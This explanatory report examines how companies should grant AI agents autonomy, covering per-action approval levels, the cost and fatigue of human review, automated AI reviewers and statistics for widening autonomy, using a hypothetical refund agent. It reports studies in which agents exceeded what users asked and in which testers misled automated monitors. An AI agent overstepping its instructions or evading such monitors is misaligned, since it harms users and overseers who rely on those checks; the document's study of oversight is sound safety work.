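The number of steps is only a rough measure of autonomy, because the refund agent can pay a stranger in one step, while a read-only agent could take 50 without doing any damage. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The figures were also more than a year old by December 2026.

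Pan and colleagues suggest that systems may continue to keep people involved as a deliberate design choice. Google, by contrast, describes L2 as a fallback when a safety check fails or a temporary stage while people learn to trust the safeguards.

### How much autonomy agents had in 2026

TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* describes the survey that best matches Google's levels. In the May 2026 survey, Bob Laliberte of theCUBE Research asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in decisions about computer networks. Only 1.2% used it just for alerts, and 10% just for recommendations. The largest group, 60%, had AI recommend a change and a person trigger the automation, which is roughly L2. Another 28.5% let AI act autonomously, up from about 20% in Laliberte's earlier surveys.

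Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a similar level but the opposite trend. In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed production changes without human review for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards this. The combined share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

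More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but the figure also fell among those buyers alone, from 88% to 61%. Still, companies rarely change their release rules that much in a month. The August survey had only 140 respondents, and the two surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so the drop may reflect who answered more than a real change in policy.

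Surveys about particular actions find much more autonomy. Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in February and March. About half reported that AI autonomously adjusted performance settings (52%), isolated risky devices (50%), restarted services (47%) or applied patches (46%). In F5's *Your next SRE might be a machine* (2026), 66% of organisations let AI automatically adjust policies and configurations to meet service targets.

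But ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* reports that 77% of respondents to an October Riverbed survey said their organisation didn't want AI to make operational decisions without human approval. Dynatrace found that humans verified 69% of agents' decisions. All four companies sell IT or monitoring software, so none is a neutral source.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because how common autonomy appears depends largely on whether a survey question names the action. A manager may happily let AI restart a frozen program but object to AI making "operational decisions", which sounds much bigger. F5's question may also have covered older kinds of automation, such as adding servers when traffic rises.

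Records of what agents did should be more reliable than opinions. Fixify (2026), which sells IT automation, analysed 147,351 planned actions at more than 40 companies from March to June 2026. Agents handled one in three IT actions, all under human analysts' supervision. The analysts stayed most closely involved in work on hardware, user identities, and employees joining or leaving.

Fixify also reports that "human oversight" fell from 27% to 16%, but the figure appears to be the share of proposed actions that analysts rejected. The agents may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped looking closely, as some reviewers seem to have done at the software company He and colleagues studied. To find out, Fixify would need someone to recheck a sample of approved actions.

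### Why permission should depend on the action

Companies seem to be giving agents autonomy for some actions and withholding it for others. Among Ivanti's respondents, 55% would never rely on AI without human review in a high-severity incident, although about half let AI do routine work alone. Ivanti recommends setting the rule for each operation, so that AI may restart a failed service but needs a person's approval to change a whole system's configuration. In Dynatrace's survey, 45% of respondents said it was difficult to decide which actions AI should take alone.

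A single level of autonomy for the whole agent works badly because its tasks vary widely in risk. If the refund company sets the level for the riskiest payments, clerks must approve all 20,000 decisions, but if it sets the level for the most common ones, nobody checks the payments that could do serious damage. An agent's success at one kind of work may also be a poor guide to how it will do at another, as Laban and colleagues found when they compared Python code with other fields.

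The company can instead set a level of autonomy for each type of action. It should consider whether it can reverse the action and how much of the system or how many customers one mistake can affect (the blast radius).

| Action | Can the company reverse it? | What one mistake can affect | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up an order | Nothing to reverse | Time, if the agent reads it wrongly | No approval needed |
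| Refund up to $500 to the original card | Only by asking for the money back | One payment of up to $500 | L3 |
| Refund more than $500 to the original card | Only by asking for the money back | One large payment | L2 |
| Refund to a different account | Rarely | Money that may go to a thief | L2 |
| Change the refund policy | Yes, but not the payments already made | Every later decision | Human only |

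If 500 of the 20,000 requests involve a large amount or a different account, clerks approve 2.5% of the decisions instead of all. The company can also make some actions easier to reverse. If it holds each payment for a day, it can cancel a wrong refund without recovering money from a customer.

The agent shouldn't decide which type an action belongs to, because it could be wrong about that too. In the system that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, each tool's definition describes its possible impact, such as whether it is safe, reversible or destructive, and software automatically flags the riskier tools for stricter review. The refund company's payment system can likewise flag refunds by amount and destination account, since it can check both. Giving the agent more freedom with "damaged goods" would be much less safe, because the agent itself decides whether a customer's photograph shows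 damage.

Even a well-chosen action type gives only a starting level of autonomy. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas point out that a rollback is usually safe, but not while the service is receiving a new configuration, so they add rules that depend on circumstances, such as banning global restarts at peak times or requiring two people to approve. Small actions can also add up, which is another reason to cap how much an agent can do in an hour. Restarting one server is harmless if others can do its work, but restarting all of them together causes an outage.

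The type of action is also a better guide to how much autonomy to allow than the severity of the incident, although Google and many of Ivanti's respondents use severity. An agent could respond to a minor alert with a drastic repair, and a severe outage might need only a restart. In Google's core infrastructure group, engineers typically have five minutes just to acknowledge an alert. During a total outage, a service with a 99.9% objective would use about 12% of its 30-day error budget in that time. In the simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, the engineer reviewed a proposed restart and approved it because it looked sound. The restart failed because the real cause was a faulty configuration, but it did no further damage. There is a good case for allowing an action like that at L3 even in a serious incident, provided that the agent hands over to a person if the action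 fails.

A company should limit how finely it divides its agent's work. If the refund company split its 20,000 monthly decisions evenly into 50 types, each type would have 400 decisions and a budget of two mistakes. The agent might then lose its autonomy on one type after three mistakes and keep it on another after one, when the difference could easily be luck.

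## When is human approval worth its cost?

Human approval is worth its cost when an agent's mistakes are expensive and fairly frequent, and reviewers catch them. A company can estimate the cost and frequency of mistakes from its own records. How many the reviewers catch is much harder to estimate, and in recent experiments people who approved an agent's actions one by one missed many mistakes.

### The break-even rule

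Suppose an action goes wrong with probability p and causes a loss L when it does. A reviewer costs c per check and catches a share d of the mistakes. Each check then prevents an average loss of d × p × L, so review pays when

d × p × L > c

or, put as an error rate, when p is above c ÷ (d × L).

At the refund company, a check takes three minutes of a clerk's time and costs $2. If clerks catch half of the mistakes and a wrong refund loses $80, review saves money only when the agent gets more than 5% of refunds wrong. An agent that meets its 99.5% objective gets no more than 0.5% wrong. The company would spend $40,000 a month checking all 20,000 decisions to prevent about $4,000 in losses.

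If a mistake costs $5,000, the threshold falls to 0.08%. At the same 0.5% error rate, each $2 check prevents $12.50 in losses on average. The company can therefore let the agent pay small refunds alone and have clerks approve large ones, even if the agent is equally accurate at both.

Tired clerks change the result. If they catch only 10% of mistakes, the thresholds are five times as high:

| Loss from one mistake | Review pays above this error rate if clerks catch 50% | If clerks catch 10% |
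| --- | --- | --- |
| $80 | 5% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 0.08% | 0.4% |

Checking the $5,000 refunds still pays at an error rate of 0.5%, but barely, since a $2 check now prevents a loss of $2.50.

The company can also use the rule to decide which refunds are large enough to review. With an error rate of 0.5% and clerks who catch half the mistakes, a check saves more than it costs when a mistake would lose more than $800. At the 0.9% error rate in the earlier example, the threshold falls to $444, so a $500 limit is reasonable. The company can also apply the rule to a single type of order, such as gift cards. If gift-card orders make up 5% of requests, the 45 gift-card mistakes in ten days came from about 333 orders, an error rate of 13.5%. Clerks should check those orders even when they are worth only $80.

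Reviewers also reject some correct decisions. If clerks reject 1% of good refunds and each such mistake costs the company $20, the average cost of a check rises by about $0.20, which cancels out the savings from checking an $80 refund. The company should still check a random sample of small refunds to estimate p, even though the individual checks lose money.

### Review capacity

Checking 20,000 decisions at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours a month. If a clerk can spend 125 hours a month on checks, the company needs eight clerks who do nothing else, and customers would still face a long queue. Requests arrive in bunches, and clerks who are always busy have no spare time to catch up. For one clerk, with requests arriving at random and some taking longer than others, the standard formula is

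average wait = review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the share of the clerk's time that the checks take. A customer waits 3 minutes on average at 50% load, 12 minutes at 80%, 27 minutes at 90% and 57 minutes at 95%. At 99% the wait is almost five hours. Customers wait less if eight clerks share one queue, but the wait still rises steeply near full load.

If more requests arrive than the clerks can check, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose the company sends its clerks 444 requests a day and they can check 200. After a week, a new request will wait more than eight days.

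Bhati argues in *Beyond Code Generation* that if a person has to read every line of code, agents can produce only as much as people can review. Amazon reportedly introduced a rule requiring sign-off from senior engineers, though the company denies it. Such a rule would limit output to what those engineers have time to review. Bhati would match the review to the risk, so a documentation change would get little checking, while a dangerous change would get independent tests, security checks and a canary release.

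### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on real use. Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions, where it could compare new and experienced users, and sampled about a million tool calls from agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading it.

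New Claude Code users (those with fewer than 50 sessions) let the agent run with all actions automatically approved in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

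Of the tool calls made by the customers' agents, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

The 73% figure is an upper limit, because Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The data also don't show which calls were tests and which affected live systems, and they cover only Anthropic's models. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo most actions. The 0.8% figure is therefore little reassurance to the refund company, whose agent makes a payment in most cases.

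The comparison between new and experienced users has its own problems. Users who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up were unusually keen and may have trusted the agent more from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have learned how to turn the prompts off.

### Active monitoring or complacency?

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it warns regulators against requiring approval for every action. It also thinks models can handle more autonomy than users give them.

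A less flattering explanation is that people got tired of the approval prompts. They may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The reasons for interrupting don't show which explanation is right. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm.

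Older research gives reason to expect complacency from people who approve an agent's commands. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Wartime research on radar operators found that they lost 10 to 15% of their efficiency after 30 minutes. A later summary of Bainbridge's paper, *Ironies of automation* (2020), quotes a claim that even a highly motivated person can't watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour, which is probably too strong given the radar finding. Approving an agent's commands has the same basic difficulty, because nearly all of them are harmless.

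Bainbridge also worried that operators who no longer do the work lose their skill, but still have to take over in the hardest cases. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think trying to preserve manual skills artificially is counterproductive, and that engineers should design safeguards instead. This may be right in the long run, but while engineers still approve repairs, they need to know what a good repair looks like.

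Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described complacency, saying that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a user may have to approve a script without seeing that it deletes files. Requiring too many approvals can leave a company with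 fewer real checks than if it had required only a few.

### How many mistakes do reviewers catch?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure their attention, researchers have to show them bad actions and see how many they stop.

Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but didn't know what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

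If the refund clerks caught 5% of mistakes at $2 per check, reviewing $80 refunds would break even only if the agent got half of them wrong. The testers probably had less reason to be careful than people working on their own systems, since nothing they broke would matter to them. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if customers interrupt it less. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to amount to good protection.

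Other experiments found better results when bad actions were common or people had more time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Results varied widely by action, with 88% letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of the actions they allowed may have been help they were happy to have, rather than failures of oversight.

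In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but had a hidden defect. The researchers had warned everyone that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). When they missed one, their confidence in their work was 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

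Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, but careful checking probably took longer too. Telling reviewers to work faster lowers c but may lower d by even more. Python beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, while advanced Python programmers resolved 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, which counts against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users develop better instincts for when to intervene.

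These results suggest that both explanations of Anthropic's usage data are partly right. Participants in the Python study readily noticed a fault when they saw a check fail. Experienced Claude Code users may likewise be good at stopping an agent that is visibly going wrong, but miss mistakes that look like finished work. This kind of monitoring suits long coding tasks that people can interrupt and undo much better than it suits refunds, because a wrong payment can look like a correct one.

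### Would fewer prompts help?

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people less often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of checks and then gets steadily worse. In the simulation, more human review made the system less safe beyond a certain point. With a capacity of 25 checks, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent the reviewer every action, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of them.

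The simulation also included an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions as cover. When it sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

The paper makes clear that these figures follow from Turan's assumptions about fatigue, and nobody has yet tested them on real reviewers. The assumption that fresh reviewers are perfect looks especially doubtful, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue during the session therefore explains only a small part of their failures.

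Yan's experiment gives another reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough. One group wrote standing rules for the assistant, such as "never spend money" or "ask before deleting". They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. In a third group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for people to decide. This group also did no better than people who saw every prompt. But the group that saw all 18 spent only about eight seconds on each, so hardly anyone had time to get tired. Fewer prompts might still help someone who handles hundreds a day.

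A quick look can still be worthwhile because eight seconds of a clerk's time costs only about nine cents. If it catches 10% of mistakes, it saves more than it costs on $80 refunds once the agent's error rate is above about 1.1%. For a $5,000 refund at a 0.5% error rate, the quick look saves $2.41 on average after costs, while the three-minute check that catches half the mistakes saves $10.50. The danger is that a company pays for quick looks but assumes it is getting careful checks.

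### Letting another AI system review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which software approves most actions. The agent can read files and edit its own project without a check, and a separate model decides whether to allow most other actions. This model quickly flags suspicious actions, then reasons more carefully about those. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

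On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, this system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The fast pass alone would have missed 6.6% of these, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

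OpenAI built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 ran inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of the remaining 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which agents overstepped their instructions.

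In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. It missed 116 commands, of which the human testers had rejected only six. Adding human approval after the automated check would have raised the share caught only from 89% to just under 90%, unless people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts.

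Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for more dangerous work.

Automated reviewers can do much worse on unfamiliar work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and warn that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

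An automated check would appeal to the refund company mainly because it is cheap. If it costs one cent per refund and catches half the mistakes, it saves more than it costs on $80 refunds at any error rate above 0.025%. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.4% of correct refunds. At the agent's target error rate, it would flag about 130 decisions a month, 50 of which would be real mistakes. Clerks could review those 130 in six and a half hours, compared with 1,000 hours for every refund. The company would first have to test the checker on its own past refunds, because a checker that is good at spotting dangerous commands may not be good at spotting a misread returns policy.

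The clerks could still approve payments that the checker was right to stop. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every unrequested action to a person, and people approved 46% of these actions. The prompts they saw described each action but didn't recommend a decision. The refund company should therefore hold flagged payments by default and tell the clerk why the checker stopped them.

### Where human attention is most useful

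People seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but at least they are reading it. One plan can also determine hundreds of later actions, so L is much larger and a careful review is easier to justify. At the refund company, the equivalent of a plan is a proposed change to the refund policy.

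Companies that build agents are moving toward more selective human approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for asking people to approve only high-impact or uncertain actions, and Perplexity and Anthropic consider approval fatigue a core weakness. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can undo the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) blames the design of agents more broadly, because developers judge agents by speed and accuracy and treat human oversight separately.

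The refund company can test its clerks by copying Anthropic's experiment. Each month, it could add 50 refunds it knows are wrong to the clerks' queue, with the payments disabled, and count how many they catch. Reviewing them would take the clerks two and a half hours. If they catch 25, the 50% in the break-even calculation is realistic. If they catch five, the company should either give them more time for fewer cases or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

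Telling clerks which planted mistakes they missed might also make them more attentive, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest the company would need to repeat the test regularly.

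## How much evidence is enough to widen autonomy?

To be 95% confident that its agent gets at least 99.5% of decisions right, a company has to check 598 independent decisions and find no mistakes. For 99.9%, it has to check about 3,000. It needs to check more if it finds a few mistakes or if its reviewers miss some. The company can't practically check enough decisions to rule out a one-in-a-million disaster, so it has to prevent disasters by limiting what the agent can do.

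### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an agent fails on each decision with probability ε, independently of its other decisions. The chance that it makes n decisions without a failure is (1 − ε)^n. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of ε at which a run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − ε). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, the upper bound is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember this rule when they read about an operation with no reported complications.

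| Failure rate to rule out | Clean decisions needed | Checking time at three minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 7.5 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the same formula to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. That figure is an upper limit. The chance that the next action fails would be one in 12, or about 8%, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The arithmetic is right, though Taneja and Weber's company makes software that holds or blocks agents' actions, so it benefits if customers find ten approvals too few.

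The more a mistake costs, the lower the error rate the company has to rule out. If clerks catch half the mistakes, reviewing $80 refunds saves more than it costs only when the error rate is above 5%, so 59 error-free decisions are enough to justify ending the review. For $5,000 refunds the threshold is 0.08%, which takes about 3,740 error-free decisions. If the company gets 500 such requests a month, that will take more than seven months.

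Waiting that long can be a mistake too. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that basing later decisions on a cautious upper bound may backfire. Reviewing 3,740 large refunds costs about $7,500. If the agent's true error rate is a tenth of the threshold, those reviews save only about $750. A company with good reason to expect a low error rate, such as a long record with very similar refunds, should include that evidence in its estimate.

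### What if the agent makes a few mistakes?

If an agent fails some test runs, the company can still show that it meets its target, but only with a larger sample. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, reports that ruling out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

Showing with 95% confidence that the refund agent fails less than 0.5% of the time takes 598 decisions if none of them fail. With one failure it takes about 950, with two about 1,260, and with ten about 3,400. The required sample grows sharply as the agent's true failure rate approaches the limit. An agent that fails 0.4% of the time would typically need about 14,000 decisions, which is three weeks of its work and 700 hours of checking.

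Requiring zero failures rejects many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.25%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 598 decisions without a mistake. If the company decides in advance to check 3,400 decisions and allow up to ten failures, the same agent passes about three-quarters of the time. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time still has only a 5% chance of passing.

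### Stopping at the first good result

These figures apply when the company chooses the sample size before it starts. In practice, a manager who wants to widen autonomy will probably look at the results every day and stop when they are good enough.

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is exactly 0.5%, so it shouldn't pass. It still has a 5% chance of passing the first test by making 598 decisions without a failure. If it has failed once, the manager waits until decision 947 and tests again, which raises the total chance of passing to 7.6%. A third test at decision 1,258 raises it to 9.4%. If the manager keeps testing this way indefinitely, the agent is certain to pass eventually.

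*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows the problem of repeated checking, using simulated surveys in which there was no effect to find. The simulation ran a test after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests found a false effect far more often than the intended 5% of the time, while tests designed for repeated checking stayed below 5%.

Requiring an unbroken run has the same weakness. Under Taneja and Weber's rule, a rejection resets the count to zero, so an agent that fails 0.5% of the time needs about 3,800 approvals on average to reach 598 in a row. They present this delay as the rule's drawback, but the reset also gives an agent unlimited attempts. Even an agent that fails 1% of the time would reach 598 in a row after about 41,000 decisions on average, or two months of the refund agent's work.

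Sequential tests correct for repeated checking. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on an imaginary betting game, and the refund company could use a simple version. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the agent fails less than 0.5% of the time. The gambler's money grows by 0.25% after each good decision and shrinks by 49.75% after each bad one. On average, the gambler breaks even if the agent fails exactly 0.5% of the time and loses money if it fails more often.

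If the game is fair or favors the house, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The company can therefore check the gambler's money after every decision and approve the agent as soon as the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of approving an agent that fails 0.5% of the time or more.

This freedom requires some extra decisions. The agent needs 1,200 clean decisions to reach $20, instead of 598, and each failure adds about 276. With ten failures, the total is about 4,000 instead of 3,400. With bigger bets, the agent would need only about 600 clean decisions, but one failure would add more than 1,000. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes so nobody has to choose one beforehand.

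Sequential tests can also save work when a result is clear early. *Physical AI* (2026) describes one that compared robot control systems as accurately as its alternatives did, with up to 32% fewer trials.

### Tests on past cases

The easiest evidence to gather comes from offline tests, in which the agent handles past cases and the company compares its answers with the right ones. The company can run thousands of these tests in an afternoon without risking any money. But somebody has to establish the right answers, and 15 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of test cases with expected results. Some of the others spent months collecting and labelling data.

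Google has one of the more developed systems for this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe software that reads chat messages, incident notes and typed commands to reconstruct what engineers did in past incidents. Google then sorts the resulting labels by quality:

- **Bronze** labels come from software that applies rules of thumb.
- **Silver** labels also come from software, but Google calibrates their confidence against gold labels and sets a minimum quality.
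- **Gold** labels are ones that human experts have verified.

Experts can't check every incident, so Google divides incidents into groups and has them check some from each. This stratified sampling ensures that experts see unusual incidents as well as common ones.

The gold labels let Google estimate how much errors in the cheaper labels distort an agent's score. Observed precision is the share of the agent's proposed repairs that match the labels, and true precision is the share that are actually right. Suppose 950 of 1,000 proposals match bronze labels, for an observed precision of 95%. Experts check a sample of the matches and find that 2% are wrong. They also check the 50 mismatches and find that the agent was right in 30 of them. That makes about 931 of the matches and 30 of the mismatches right, for a true precision of about 96%. With different label errors, true precision could also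 be lower than 95%.

Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the agent's reasoning and its use of tools, while fixed rules score the final action. The action must exactly match the gold label, including the program and version. This denies credit to vague answers such as "rollback", but it also marks a different repair as wrong even if it would have worked.

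When an incident ends, Google asks the on-call engineer to accept, change or reject a suggested record of the repair, and uses the result as a gold label. This saves a lot of work, but tired engineers may accept a wrong record as easily as they approve a wrong action, so I would want a second expert to recheck some of the accepted records.

Even perfect labels on past cases can't show what would have happened after a different action. For example, if the refund agent is tested on a past case and asks for a photograph that nobody requested at the time, the record won't contain the customer's reply.

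### Evidence from live cases

In shadow mode, the agent works on live cases, but the company records its decisions without carrying them out. The refund agent would decide each request alongside a clerk, and the company would compare their decisions. This tests the agent on current requests, including those involving new products and frauds that aren't in the old cases. Someone still has to judge the disagreements, because the clerk may be wrong. The comparison also won't reveal a mistake that both of them make.

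The closest evidence on how well such tests predict real behaviour comes from chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes tests that run a new model on past conversations with users. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. For smaller changes, assuming that the old rate would continue was more accurate than the tests in six of nine categories. Shadow mode may therefore show that an agent misbehaves twice as often as its predecessor, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.5% from one of 0.6%.

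Once clerks approve the agent's proposals and the company pays them, the company also learns how customers respond. But it risks counting only the approved proposals. Taneja and Weber note that if reviewers reject the bad cases, a clean record is evidence about the reviewers, and widening autonomy removes them. Taneja and Weber know of no way to solve this problem from the approval records alone.

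Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because a trained driver takes over when a crash seems likely. They analyse each takeover to work out what the car would have done. The refund company should likewise count every rejected proposal as a failure if the payment would have been wrong. It also has to allow for the mistakes its clerks miss. If they catch half, 10 justified rejections suggest 20 bad proposals in total.

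A canary release lets the agent handle a small share of cases without the clerk. If the company lets the agent pay a random 5% of refunds alone, that is about 33 a day, so it would take 18 days to reach 598. An agent with an error rate at the 0.5% limit would make about three mistakes in that time, costing $240 if each loses $80. For $5,000 refunds, three mistakes would cost $15,000, so there is good reason to collect more evidence in shadow mode first.

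The canary shows whether clerks had been correcting problems that nobody recorded. But some problems appear only at full scale. For example, fraudsters may not notice that a certain story fools the agent until the agent handles every request instead of one in 20, and they may then share the story.

After widening autonomy, the company can keep auditing a random sample of the agent's work. This gives the most direct evidence because the agent is working under the conditions the company wants to know about, but by then its mistakes have reached customers. A monthly audit of 598 decisions, or 3% of the work, would probably detect a failure rate that had risen to 1%, but it would miss a single disastrous payment 97% of the time.

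The company shouldn't simply add up clean decisions from these sources. For example, 300 from old cases and 298 from a canary count as 598 only if the old cases are as difficult as the new ones and the answers are equally reliable.

### Where the arithmetic is too optimistic

The zero-failure rule depends on three assumptions: decisions are independent, they come from the same mix of cases the agent will meet later, and the company recognises every failure. Each of these can be wrong for refunds.

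**The mix of cases may change.** In the earlier example, the agent got 13.5% of gift-card orders wrong and about 0.24% of the others. With gift cards at 5% of requests, its overall error rate was 0.9%. If they rise to 20% after Christmas, the rate becomes 2.9%, although the agent hasn't changed. Li and colleagues show how to correct for a difference between the test and the real work, but the company has to know what the difference is. If gift cards make up half the test but 5% of real requests, the company counts each gift-card failure as 0.1 failures and each other failure as 1.9.

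Testing each type of order separately helps, but the more types a company tests, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by luck. Taneja and Weber note that a company testing 100 types of action at 95% confidence should expect about five to pass wrongly. That is the worst case, which assumes all 100 are exactly at the limit.

**Errors may be correlated.** Suppose the 598 decisions cover 30 products, about 20 each, and mistakes about the same product have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. The sample is then equivalent to about 206 independent decisions, which rule out only failure rates above 1.4%. The company should spread its sample over many products and several weeks instead of taking it from one busy day.

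**Auditors may mislabel decisions.** If they notice only half of the mistakes, the company needs 1,197 apparently clean decisions to rule out a 0.5% failure rate. If they notice only 10%, it needs 5,990. Auditors may also mark good refunds as mistakes, and if they do so 1% of the time, even a perfect agent would miss the target.

A language model can label cases cheaply, as long as people check a random sample and the company corrects for the model's errors. When Li and colleagues tried this on records of coding agents, their method cut the number of labels that needed checking from 3,045 to 896, but it needed 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. This suits a company with many cases and few experts. Two teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues send a model's low-confidence judgements to experts and have people check some of the high-confidence ones.

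**Outcomes may arrive late.** One of those teams, whose agent handles insurance approvals, learns of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. If half of all mistakes surface within a week, a record that is clean after a week is no stronger evidence than a clean report from an auditor who catches half. The company may also have replaced the model by the time the results are complete, and it is unclear how much they apply to the new one.

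### Failures nobody has seen yet

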